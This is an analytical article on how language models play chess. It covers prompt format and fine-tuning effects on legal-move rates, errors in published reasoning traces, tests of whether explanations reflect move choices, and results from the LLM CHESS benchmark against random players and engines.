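*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* provides the most detailed evidence on OpenAI's own chat models. It tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model of the same generation as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, on recorded games cut off at a random point from the third move on. The model had to give the next move at temperature 1. The study measured how often the model's moves were illegal and how much worse its legal moves were than Stockfish 16's choices.

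One group of prompts put the whole game so far into a single user message, written as a normal sequence of numbered moves. The other split the same moves into a conversation, with White's moves in the user's messages and Black's in the assistant's replies, or the reverse. The conversational format, which is how a person would naturally play chess with a chatbot, led to more illegal moves and worse legal ones.

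The prompt's wording also mattered, often in ways that are hard to predict. Telling the model to play at a 2000 level made almost no difference. It helped a lot to add a line after the game repeating the request for a move in algebraic notation without commentary. Adding three examples of the desired output made the model play much worse. One example, "aRxd3#", was not valid notation (it should be "Raxd3#"), and none of the three came with a game in which the move could be played.

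The next table gives the study's illegal move rates, excluding prompts that often produced something other than a chess move. The last column is the chance of making 40 legal moves in a row if the error rate were the same at every move.

| Model and prompt | Illegal moves | 40 legal moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, game record, as White | about 0.1% | 96% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, game record, as Black | about 0.25% | 90% |
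| gpt-3.5-turbo, best prompt | about 5% | 13% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, worst prompt | just over 25% | 0.001% |

So even with the best prompt, the chat model would rarely finish a long game if the harness ended the game at the first illegal move. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which models play whole games through a conversation, found that four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo likewise lost all of their 30 games because they made too many wrong actions.

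When the chat model made legal moves with the best prompts, its average loss against Stockfish was not clearly different from that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. This average makes the chat model look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out the positions where the model made an illegal move, which were probably harder than the rest. According to the study, most of its models looked better as Black for the same reason. But only about one position in twenty was left out. This suggests that tuning did not destroy the model's chess knowledge, because its legal moves should otherwise have been much worse than the completion model's.

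The chat model also still imitated the players whose games it was shown. It was much better at finding the best next move in games between players rated at least 1800 on Lichess than in games between players rated below 1400, even though the prompt asked for good moves in both cases.

The study then fine-tuned the model separately on each prompt format, using the best of several moves the model had generated. This removed most of the differences that wording caused among the whole-game prompts, but the model still made more illegal moves in conversations. The version fine-tuned on conversations agreed with the fine-tuned whole-game versions less often than the original model did when given whole-game prompts. Training on conversations had apparently improved some other way of choosing moves without activating the one that game records activate. No fine-tuned version played legal moves as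 consistently as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

Readers of the study thought its title claimed too much, because the training might have been too short or OpenAI's fine-tuning service too weak. The service probably used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. One reader suggested testing full retraining on a model built from scratch, with half chess and half web text. These are fair objections to the claim that fine-tuning can't recover the skill, but they don't affect the finding that the same model, given the same moves, plays differently depending on how the text divides them.

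### Repeating the game before the move

A week after the first experiment, Dynomight published a follow-up, *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. Dynomight's main explanation was now that a completion model naturally produces a good next move, and that recasting the task as a conversation makes the result much worse. After a lot of work on the prompt, Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

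Two changes to the prompt helped most. One was to include three examples, each with a game as input and a valid move as output. The other, which Dynomight called regurgitation, was to have the model write out the entire game so far before adding its move. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but Willison found those results less convincing than the prompting results.

The earlier position after 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3, with Black to move, shows why the repetition could help. A completion model continues the record after "2. Nf3". A chat model receives an instruction, the moves, and then a marker that opens the assistant's reply. Its next token begins that reply, and replies in its tuning data usually began with words. A bare chess move is unusual there, even though the game's moves appear a few lines earlier.

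If the model has to repeat the game before it moves, its reply begins with "1. e4 c5 2. Nf3", which is easy for a language model to copy. Although the model is still in a conversation, the text just before its next token is now a game record, the form of text from which it learned chess, so the natural continuation is a move by Black.

A model that copies out the game so far before each of its moves would have to write a total of 1,560 earlier half-moves when playing White in a 40-move game. Copying also adds a new source of error, since one wrong move in the copy would lead the model to continue a different game.

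Willison describes the benefit slightly differently, as a way for the model to reconstruct the state of the board. Writing more text does give a model more computation before it chooses a move, which is also how a reasoning trace is supposed to help. The follow-up doesn't separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of having a game record to continue. The experiments with gpt-3.5-turbo show that format matters even without extra output, since the model wrote only a move in both cases. To test the effect of extra computation, researchers could have the model repeat the game in ordinary sentences ("the white knight goes to f3"), which would give it as much text to write but no game record to continue.

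*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes an earlier prompt that also used the full list of moves, supplying it in the user's message at every turn. With this prompt, ChatGPT reached an estimated 1000 Elo and played legal moves until about move 20 or 30. Dynomight's prompt instead made the model write the list in its reply, immediately before its move.

### Hidden skill and missing skill

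Three examples and a copy of the game bring GPT-4o close to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, though they contain almost no information about how to play well. The skill must therefore already have been in GPT-4o's parameters, and the ordinary chat prompt failed to elicit it. This appears to explain most of the weak play of OpenAI's chat models from 2023 and 2024. Carlini pointed out that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was instruction-tuned, and that tuning evidently left its chess skill intact too.

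Tuning may still have done some damage. GPT-4o is being compared with an older model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's own base model. If that base model plays much better than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, then tuning has made GPT-4o worse, even if it matches the older model. *Teaching LLMs chess, the hard way* (2025) offers weak evidence that larger base models were better. It reports that GPT-4's base model wrote better chess analyses for use as training data than the GPT-3.5 instruct model did. The illegal moves that gpt-3.5-turbo still made after fine-tuning could also be a sign of damage, or they could come from a chat format whose effects the fine-tuning was too weak to undo.

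Specialised training can weaken a model's other abilities. *UniMaia* (2026) gives an example in the opposite direction, where chess training seemed to weaken instruction following. The project steers a chess-playing network with written instructions, which a language model called ChessGPT-base reads. When the researchers first tuned this language model to predict moves directly, the whole system performed worse, which they took as a sign that it had become worse at following instructions. Putting an explicit separator between the instruction and the game recovered a little of the loss, so there too format explained only part of the problem.

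The open models of 2024 probably never learned to play chess well. Neither the base nor the chat versions played well, and their developers had not reported having anything like OpenAI's collection of games. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the models were given an instruction-style prompt, and the base models might have played better from a plain game record.

A developer could settle these questions by giving the same bare game records to one model before and after chat tuning, then giving the tuned version the same games as a conversation. The difference between the two versions on bare records would measure the damage from tuning, and the difference between the tuned version's two results would measure the effect of the format. No such test seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) complained in *ChessQA* that existing evaluations were too narrow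 and improvised to measure how a model's understanding of chess varies with its post-training (all tuning after the base model).

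## How reasoning models work out a move

Dynomight's best prompt made a chat model copy out the game before it moved. A reasoning model also writes a lot of text before it moves, but it writes an analysis of the position. To find a sound move this way, the model has to track where the pieces stand, generate candidate moves, work out the opponent's replies, choose a move, and check that it is legal. A mistake in one step can carry over into the next.

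### A published trace, checked against the board

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) print a trace in which this happens in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*. To get examples of written reasoning for training a small model, they had Llama 4 Maverick, a chat model from Meta, think in writing about chess positions before it answered. Llama 4 Maverick is not a reasoning model, but the trace has the same form as a reasoning model's.

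It is Black's turn. The model starts by copying out the board as a diagram. These are the three rows nearest Black, with dots for empty squares:

```
8 | r n . q . b n r
7 | p . . . p k . p
6 | . p . . . . p .
    a b c d e f g h
```

The model then describes the position, and its first observation is already wrong. Several of its later claims also contradict its own diagram:

| What the model wrote | What its diagram shows |
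|---|---|
| Black's king is exposed on e7 | The king is on f7, and e7 holds a pawn |
| Black is unlikely to castle soon | The king has left e8, so Black can never castle |
| The rook on f8 could come into play | f8 holds a bishop, and the rooks are on a8 and h8 |
| The pawn move g7g6 is too passive | g7 is empty, and a pawn is already on g6 |
| The knight move b8c6 supports the pawn push d7d5 | There is no pawn on d7 |

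The correct squares were just a few lines earlier in the text. Three of the wrong claims would fit an ordinary game, in which Black has pawns on d7 and g7 at the start and a rook on f8 after castling kingside. The model may have been describing a typical position instead of this one.

The errors then affect the choice of move. The model considers g7g6, which is illegal, and rejects it only because it seems passive. It settles on b8c6, partly to support a pawn that does not exist. This move is legal only because the knight really is on b8. The model mentions looking for tactical shots, but it never writes down a reply by White, so the trace contains no calculation.

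Dionisopoulos and colleagues selected these traces, including this one, by the quality of the final move. They acknowledge that such traces are prone to invented details.

### Lines of moves and engine search

A model trained on chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does write out replies. Its trace consists only of moves, without any prose. In one example White is to move, and the trace has seven entries, with 22 half-moves in all. Five of the entries begin with the knight retreat Nh3, one with Nxf7 and one with the bishop move Bf4. The second entry runs:

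Nh3 Ne5, Qxf7# Nxf7

The model marks the queen's capture on f7 with #, the sign for checkmate, which ends the game, yet Black replies by capturing the queen. Black's knight can do this because it has just moved from c6 to e5, where it guards f7. In the next entry the knight stays on c6, and the model again marks the queen's capture on f7 as mate. It seems to have added the sign in the earlier entry without accounting for the knight's new square.

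An error at the end of a line can change the model's evaluation of the first move. Nh3 appears to win after the reply Ne5 if the model accepts the mate sign as correct, but counting the capture shows that White has lost the queen.

An engine avoids this kind of error because it updates an exact board after every half-move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues wrote a program that turns Stockfish's search into sentences, and one of its samples shows what a trace would look like if it really followed an engine. White considers three moves, and the evaluations are in centipawns from White's side:

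| White's move | Black's reply | White's best continuation | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to e1 | Bishop to g7 | Pawn to a4 | −56 |
| Queen to e1 | Pawn to h5 | Knight to d5 | −38 |
| Rook to e1 | Pawn to f5 | Knight to d5 | +4 |
| Knight takes e5 | (not explored) | (not explored) | −464 |

After the queen move, Black would choose the bishop reply because it leaves White worse off, so the queen move is worth −56. The rook move is worth +4, so White plays it. The program drops the knight capture as soon as it has the score.

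The comparison works because every line ends in a number on the same scale. Llama 4 Maverick called g7g6 "too passive" and b8c6 a "solid developmental move", but such phrases do not show how much better one move is than the other. They can also be false, even when an engine has supplied the calculation. In another experiment, Dionisopoulos and colleagues gave a language model a position, a line of up to five half-moves, all but the first chosen by an engine, and the final board. In the sample they print, the model wrote that Black ends up a pawn down, and they note that no such imbalance exists.

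*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) uses traces built from Stockfish's analysis, so that a program can check each claim separately. It finds that a general language model has much less difficulty with claims that follow from the rules, such as whether a move captures something, than with claims that depend on long-term consequences, such as the best continuation or the chance of winning.

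### Keeping track of the board

A model can't judge a position correctly if it has the pieces on the wrong squares. A FEN gives the model the position directly, but with a game record the model has to replay the moves from the start, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out. *ChessArena* (2025), a test in which language models play chess, uses FEN for this reason. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, all identified the pieces in a FEN with high accuracy but still played rather weakly.

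One reason may be that the FEN describes only the position before the analysis starts. If a reasoning model considers the line 2... d6 3. d4 cxd4 4. Nxd4 from the earlier position after 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3, the FEN in the prompt is out of date on six squares (c5, d2, d4, d6, d7 and f3) by the end of the line. The model has to track these changes to judge the line, so it must replay each line it considers like a short game record.

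Language models can learn to track a chess position from the moves alone. Toshniwal et al., in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained models only on move sequences. With enough training games, the models tracked the pieces and predicted legal moves with high accuracy, but they did much worse when they could not look back over the whole game. More recently, Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, used millions of real games to build a benchmark in which a model has to give the exact board after a sequence of moves.

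General-purpose models are less dependable. Tadepalli, who has played several of them, says most games go wrong after about 15 normal moves, when the model starts to get the positions of pieces wrong.

A comparison by Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggests that reasoning helps models make legal moves more than it helps them choose among legal moves. They gave models 400 positions without a list of legal moves. Llama 4 Maverick made a legal move in 42% of them, and gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, did so in 94%. The legal moves were similar in quality, averaging 0.62 for Llama and 0.66 for gpt-oss-120b on a scale where the worst legal move in a position scores 0 and the best scores 1. However, the two models differ in more than reasoning, and Llama's average leaves out the many positions in which it failed to make a legal move. If those positions were harder, the true difference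 in quality is larger than 0.04.

A benchmark called ChessBench has a measure for legal play, which it calls coherence:

coherence = (share of moves that are legal) × (share of games with no illegal move)

These figures are second-hand, taken from a summary of the results in *ChessBench* (2026) by Claude, Anthropic's language model. The last two columns are calculated from the formula. The second-to-last column gives the highest possible share of games with an illegal move. The last column gives the error rate per move if games last 40 moves and every move carries the same risk.

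| Model | Coherence | Games with an illegal move, at most | Illegal moves, if the risk is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 11.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 19.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | 23.6% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 0.716 | 28.4% | 0.8% |

These error rates are low, but they add up over the many moves of a game. In Acher's games, 99.7% of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's moves were legal and 84% of its games had no illegal move. That would give this 2023 completion model a coherence of about 0.84, between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of its failures were result marks and comments, and without them it would score about 0.98. The comparison is rough because the harnesses differed, but it doesn't suggest that written analysis has made models more reliable at legal play than continuing a game record did.

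According to the summary, the models play weakly because they lose track of the board, but its rankings do not fit this explanation well. GPT-5.4 ranks first for coherence but only fourth for playing strength, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first for strength and third for coherence, so move choice must also affect how well a model plays.

The summary's main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%, so working out the legal moves was a large part of the difficulty. With the list, Claude Opus could copy a move without knowing where the pieces were, but it still gave an illegal answer 27% of the time. Some of its failures must have been failures to follow the instructions or the required format.

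### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A model that has seen a position many times in training may simply remember a good move. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested how much models depend on this. They could not inspect the training data, so they collected three sets of 500 positions that should differ in familiarity:

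- Opening positions that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in Lichess's database of master games.
- Positions after ten random legal moves by each side, none of them in that database.
- Scrambled positions, with the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

Each model received the position in FEN and had to give the strongest move. Pleiss and colleagues used Stockfish 17.1 to measure each move's loss in centipawns. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves the full 1,000.

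They ran GPT-5 with minimal and with moderate reasoning. The paper gives some of the averages directly, and the others follow from its percentages:

| Positions | Loss, minimal reasoning | Loss, moderate reasoning | Tokens per move, moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings | 51 | 12 | 3,400 |
| After random moves | 493 | 72 | 11,800 |
| Scrambled | 846 | 299 | 17,000 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in at least 70% of the scrambled positions, and even its legal moves there were no better than random ones. Other companies' models showed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.6 made illegal moves in 2% of openings, 17% of positions after random moves and 72% of scrambled positions. For Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 0.2%, 8% and 52%. (Claude Opus was thus legal 28% of the time even in scrambled positions, so ChessBench's 8% probably reflects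 another version of the model or a harder format.)

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns, because the rules are the same in every position. But the rules can be harder to follow in scrambled positions, where the player to move may already be in check, which makes most moves illegal. This rarely happens in a well-known opening.

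Comparisons of move quality have a similar problem. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's loss was 16 times as high in scrambled positions as in openings. Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess engine that learned by playing against itself and never studied human games, made no illegal moves, but its average loss also varied about fourteenfold, from 4 centipawns in one set of positions to 54 in another. Harder positions, or larger losses per mistake, therefore probably explain part of GPT-5's increase.

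Acher's games with random openings also suggest that unfamiliar positions need not cause illegal moves, since gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct rarely made any in those games. But that model received the game record, while the newer models received only a FEN.

What reasoning adds is less clear. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that it mainly amplifies what a model remembers, because the relative improvement per 1,000 tokens was 22.5% in openings, 7.2% after random moves and 3.8% in scrambled positions. Measured in centipawns, however, the improvement per 1,000 tokens was smallest in openings, at about 12, compared with about 36 after random moves and 32 in scrambled positions. Pleiss and colleagues prefer the relative figure because the models had far more room for improvement in the unfamiliar positions. But the relative figure also puts those positions at a disadvantage, because GPT-5 wrote three to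 five times as much about them.

Reasoning reduced the loss by 77% in openings and by 85% after random moves. If it mostly helped the model remember, the reduction should have been larger in openings. GPT-5 must have worked something out in positions it had almost certainly never seen. Its ability to do so was limited in scrambled positions, where the average loss was 299 after about 17,000 tokens. That average includes illegal moves, which count as 1,000 each. If a quarter of the moves were illegal, they alone would account for 250, so the average does not mean that a typical move lost a knight.

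For *Chess Puzzles*, Epoch AI generated 100 puzzles that appear in no other source. A model cannot have memorised them, although it may have seen similar ones.

### Whether the trace leads to the move

In its trace, Llama 4 Maverick wrote a mostly false analysis and then chose an acceptable knight move. The network might have favoured that move from the start, much as a completion model would, and written the analysis to fit it.

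Dionisopoulos and colleagues found signs of this in the small models they trained. They first taught one model to name the best move immediately and another to write a line of four to six half-moves with an evaluation. They then trained both by reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for their answers, and used gpt-oss-120b to judge whether each final answer agreed with the reasoning before it. The two models ended up about equally strong. The one that had learned whole lines mostly chose moves that fitted its reasoning, while the one that had learned single moves often gave a good move that had little to do with its reasoning.

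That second model had improved without writing longer traces or resorting to trivial moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it could find moves internally but was bad at putting its reasons into words, so it may have been justifying a choice it had already made. Their measure only tests whether the trace agrees with the move, so gpt-oss-120b would also count a trace as faithful if a model decided first and then wrote a trace to fit.

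Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested whether an explanation contains enough information to identify the move. Her main experiment used explanations for 200 endgame puzzles, written on request by GPT-4.1-mini, a chat model. She removed every direct mention of the move and asked three language models, including GPT-4.1-mini, to guess the move from the position and the remaining text.

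The explanations pointed to the model's own choice much more often than to the correct move. When GPT-4.1-mini guessed the move from them, it recovered its original choice 38% to 40% of the time, depending on the style of explanation, and found the puzzle's solution only 6% to 9% of the time.

But GPT-4.1-mini might have chosen the same move again without an explanation. The other two models recovered the chosen move only 6% to 10% of the time. On a subset of 50 puzzles, one of them, Llama 3.3, recovered the move 4.7% of the time from the position alone and 7.3% with the masked explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. With the unmasked explanation it recovered the move 68% of the time, mostly because the text included the move.

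This suggests that the explanations contain almost no information, though the result may be partly because the guessers were weak. Llama 3.3 produced a readable move only about half the time when given only the position. A strong player might recover more from a description such as "activate the rook behind the passed pawn".

Chess vocabulary in an explanation did not indicate that the move was correct. In rook endings, explanations that mentioned a typical theme had a higher recovery rate than the others (52% compared with 40%), but their moves were correct less often (9% compared with 14%).

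In another experiment, Parfenova gave Qwen2.5-32B a position together with an explanation from a different puzzle and measured the probability it assigned to each legal move. The share of puzzles in which the correct move was among its top three fell from 42% to 26% with brief explanations, and from 40% to 22% with explanations written as calculations. Unrelated text in a model's context can therefore change how it ranks moves, so a false statement in a reasoning trace can also lead to a worse move.

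All of these explanations came from a chat model. A researcher could test a reasoning model by altering one claim in its trace, for example by moving a rook to the wrong square, and checking whether the final move changes. If the move usually stayed the same, the trace would have little effect on the model's choice. Ciancarini and Pareschi list faithful explanation among the least explored questions in chess research.

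### The shallow-search objection

Sceptics of early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, argued that the models had improved at chess simply by running a small tree search in words, using an enormous amount of computation. An ordinary program that looks three half-moves ahead and counts the pieces can probably beat an opponent that moves at random, so the same result from a language model is little evidence that it understands chess.

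Reasoning through chess moves is expensive. *LLMs and path autonomy* describes two games between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with high reasoning effort. The moves that needed the most reasoning took about 25,000 output tokens each. GPT-5.5 won the first game in 39 moves for $8, or about 20 cents a move. An engine can search millions of positions for a tiny fraction of that price. In the second game, GPT-5.5 used up its budget, fell back on random moves and lost.

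A model cannot write out a full search at this rate of token use, though. With 30 legal moves at each turn, three half-moves lead to 27,000 positions, more than the number of tokens in the longest of those traces. If the model searches in its trace, it has to choose a few moves and ignore the rest.

Searching selectively can be reasonable. Ciancarini and Pareschi trace selective search back to Claude Shannon, who in 1950 distinguished programs that examine all moves to a uniform depth from programs that follow only promising ones. They also cite research showing that expert players recognise patterns that help them choose which moves to analyse, rather than simply searching more than others. A reasoning model may likewise get its candidate moves from the ability that lets a completion model play without any analysis. If so, the search in its trace is only part of how it chooses a move.

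The trace in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* partly supports the sceptics, since it consists of a few short lines of play, the longest with seven half-moves. In unfamiliar positions, GPT-5 wrote more and its moves improved a great deal, which is also consistent with some kind of search.

Other evidence suggests that these models search less reliably than a very simple program. In a game against Tadepalli, the reasoning model o4-mini-high allowed a mate in one within the first six moves, and when he asked about it, its answer was that there had been no better move. The stronger o3 blundered into checkmate after 16 moves. GPT-4o, a chat model, played 24 fairly good moves before it began referring to pieces that weren't on the board. These are single games by one user, so they do not show that GPT-4o is the better player. But a program that checks every reply to each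 of its own moves will always avoid a mate in one if it can. If each side has 30 legal moves, that takes only 900 pairs of moves, few enough to write out in a long reasoning trace.

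## Reasoning and non-reasoning models under one set of rules: the LLM CHESS experiments

Measuring how much written analysis adds to a model's play takes many games by many models under the same rules, rather than a few games by one user. *LLM CHESS*, by Sai Kolasani, Maxim Saplin and six colleagues, makes such a comparison. The models first played an opponent that moved at random, and the best then played a chess engine.

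### Saplin's first tests

The benchmark grew out of an exercise in an online course, in which two language models moved pieces by calling the functions of a chess program. The exercise stopped after three turns. In *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, Saplin reports that he raised the limit to 200 and found that neither side could give checkmate, even when he told one of them to play like a beginner. He then chose a weaker opponent, a player that moves at random. In late 2024 he had 13 chat models play hundreds of games against it, and none of them won. GPT-4 Turbo did best, drawing 93% of its games.

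Saplin also asked the models to reflect before they moved. His prompt told them to shortlist the most valuable moves, consider the opponent's replies and then rank the list again. These are roughly the steps a reasoning model goes through, but the results did not improve.

His printed example helps explain why. The model, playing Black near the start of a game, shortlists the pawn move h7h6 partly because it supposedly prepares a fianchetto. In a fianchetto, a bishop moves to the square left by the pawn in front of the knight, so Black would have to move the g-pawn, not the h-pawn. The model's new ranking demotes h7h6 but keeps g8f6 in first place.

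In January 2025, Saplin reported that o1-preview and o1-mini had become the first models to win games he considered meaningful. DeepSeek-R1 followed within days. After more games, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o also had a few wins, but they usually had less material left than the random player. Reinforcement learning thus seems to have achieved something that asking models to reflect did not, although o1 also differs from the chat models in other ways.

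Being labeled a "reasoning model" did not guarantee success. In *Deepseek R1 vs OpenAI o1*, Saplin wrote that OpenAI's o1 was the only reasoning model that had impressed him before R1 appeared. Beating a random player is also a low bar, since o1-mini had lost to Stockfish's lowest level in Dynomight's experiment.

Written analysis may still help chat models a little. *ChessArena* found that models played much worse when the rules forbade written reasoning. Saplin counted only wins and draws, and almost every game ended in a draw or a disqualification, so he could have missed a small improvement in the moves.

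### How a game works

In the published benchmark, the harness starts a new conversation every turn. It tells the model that it is a professional chess player with the black pieces and asks it to reply with one of three commands. `get_current_board` returns a diagram of the position, `get_legal_moves` returns the legal moves, and `make_move` plays a move written in UCI, such as `make_move e7e5`. The model typically requests the board, then the legal moves, and then makes its move.

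The model loses if it has not moved after ten exchanges, or if it makes three attempts without giving a valid command. A game that reaches 100 moves by each side is a draw.

The harness doesn't show the model any earlier moves. The team left them out because an engine can choose a move from the position alone, and in early trials the longer prompts also made some models worse at following the instructions.

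Each model played 30 games against the random player, which the team chose so that chess skill would matter as little as possible. A draw counts as half a win, so a model can score 50% by moving its pieces back and forth for 100 moves without losing.

### Results against the random player

The paper compares 15 reasoning models with 29 non-reasoning models. Its averages, as shares of all games, are:

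| Outcome | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Loss through failed instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Loss by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |

These averages seem to cover more models than the paper states. It lists another 35 models, a few of them reasoning models, that lost every game by failing to follow instructions, and the averages match its detailed results only if those models are included. Without them, the reasoning models win about 53% of games on average and the others about 1%, while losses from failing to follow instructions drop to about 9% and 41%, respectively. The gap in wins therefore remains, but many of the failures in the table come from models that could not take part in the test.

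Seven of the better chat models, including GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and two versions of GPT-4o, never lost a game by failing to follow instructions, but they rarely beat an opponent that moved at random. In 330 games they had 4 wins, 301 draws, nearly all at the move limit, and 25 losses, all by checkmate. They used the commands correctly and could see every legal move, so failed instructions do not explain why they won so rarely.

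At the other end, o3 (medium) won all 30 games, in an average of about 20 moves, and it also won all 48 games in a longer run. The word in brackets is the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes before it answers.

Some reasoning models scored poorly. DeepSeek-R1 won 7 of 31 games and lost 18 because it failed to follow instructions. It was never checkmated, so its 32% score is weak evidence of how well it plays chess. The reasoning model o3-mini (low) scored 37.5%, below a dozen chat models.

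The averages compare models from different companies and of different sizes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a closer comparison because it played both with and without its thinking mode:

| | Wins | Draws | Losses by checkmate | Losses through failed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking, 42 games | 2 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| With thinking, 37 games | 9 | 28 | 0 | 0 |

Thinking removed both kinds of loss and raised the score from 40.5% to 62.2%, but most games were still draws.

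### Blunders and reasoning effort

The team also judged individual moves with Stockfish 17. It converted each evaluation c, in centipawns, into an estimated chance of winning with a formula from Lichess:

chance of winning = 100% / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × c))

A move that lowers this chance by at least 30 percentage points counts as a blunder. A move that takes a player from an even position to −300 lowers the chance of winning from 50% to about 25%, which is not quite a blunder. A drop from +1000 to +600 lowers it by only about 7 percentage points. The measure therefore misses many poor moves by a side that is far ahead, as a competent player would usually be against a random one.

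| Model | Tokens per move | Blunders | Best moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8 | 31.3% | 4.1% | 30.4% |
| o4-mini (low) | 680 | 11.2% | 10.8% | 70.9% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 2,156 | 4.2% | 19.5% | 84.3% |
| o4-mini (high) | 5,695 | not given | not given | 96.1% |

The scores come from the longer runs, so they differ slightly from those for 30 games. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on almost one in three moves and o4-mini (medium) on about one in 24. GPT-4.1-mini is only one chat model, and not one of the better ones, so the paper's comparison probably overstates the usual gap in blunder rates between chat and reasoning models.

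Comparing effort settings gives better evidence that reasoning helps, because the model stays the same. Grok 3 Mini, a reasoning model from xAI, also improved with effort, from 58.7% at low to 86.4% at high, as did o3-mini, from 37.5% at low to 67.0% at medium. An earlier version of *LLM CHESS* reports that Grok 3 Mini's blunder rate fell from 13.6% at low effort to 4.9% at high effort.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote about 8 tokens per move, little more than the command itself, which left almost no room for analysis. But writing more did not help every chat model. One version of DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 410 tokens per move and scored 5.6%.

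Running several copies of a model in parallel brought little benefit. Three or five copies of o4-mini (low) each proposed a reply, and o4-mini (medium) combined the replies into one. Against the engine's weakest level, the version with three copies did slightly better than o4-mini (medium) alone, and the version with five did slightly worse. Adding copies would not help if they tend to overlook the same things.

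### Games against an engine

Games against a random player could not distinguish the best models from one another, so the team had eight combinations of model and reasoning effort play against the chess engine Komodo Dragon. The engine's developers estimate its level 1 at about 250 on the chess.com rating scale, and each further level adds 125 points. o3 (low) scored 82% against level 1 and 72% against level 5, but only 3% against level 10, which corresponds to 1375. From these results, the team estimated o3 (low)'s rating at about 758, the highest in the paper. The average for chess.com users is 611.

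In *LLMs vs Chess*, Ozsvald (2026) got a similar result with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and two others each lost all six of their games to Stockfish's lowest level, which he tentatively rates at 1350. The sample of 24 games is small, and the two engines' rating scales may not agree.

More reasoning effort also helped against the chess engine Komodo Dragon. Against the engine's level 1, o4-mini scored 30% at low effort, 54% at medium and 61% at high. The increase from low to medium is equivalent to about 170 rating points.

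But o4-mini (high) sometimes reasoned for too long. It exceeded the harness's ten-minute limit per reply in 14 of 63 games against the two weakest levels, and four of six games still timed out when the team raised the limit to an hour.

The paper says that timeouts against the engine counted as losses, but the scores it lists appear to leave them out. Counting them lowers o4-mini (high) from 61% to 50% at level 1, just below the medium setting. The team suspects that a fault in how OpenAI's servers handle high reasoning effort caused the timeouts, so these losses may also be unrelated to how well the model plays.

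The team also compared the ratings with scores on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test, and found a correlation of 0.69. It interprets this as a sign that chess draws on the same reasoning abilities. With so few models, however, the correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

### Chess skill and the interface

A model can play badly in this test because it is weak at chess or because it handles the commands poorly. To see how much the interface matters, the team changed one part of it at a time and had o4-mini (low) and Grok 3 Mini (low) play 30 games against the random player in each version. These are the scores in per cent:

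| Change to the test | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both in the prompt, so the model only names a move | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board drawn with letters | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Board as FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board as FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Earlier moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |
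| Earlier moves added, and the model only names a move | 66.7 | 95.0 |
| Model plays White | 78.3 | 83.3 |

With only 30 games per version, differences of up to 11 to 13 points could easily be chance. The improvement of o4-mini from 73.3 to 96.7 is well beyond that, but Grok 3 Mini's 10-point improvement from the same change could easily be chance.

In the longer run of 74 games under the standard rules, o4-mini never lost through failed instructions, so mistakes with the commands do not explain why it had been losing about a quarter of its points. It missed points almost entirely because it drew 41 games, 21 at the move limit and 13 by stalemate, where the opponent has no legal move but is not in check. The simpler format must therefore have led the model to choose better moves.

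A score therefore can't be divided neatly into chess skill and skill with the interface. In the standard version, a model can ask for the legal moves and play one without looking at the board. At low effort, it may also think too little in each of several short replies. Either could explain the improvement, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

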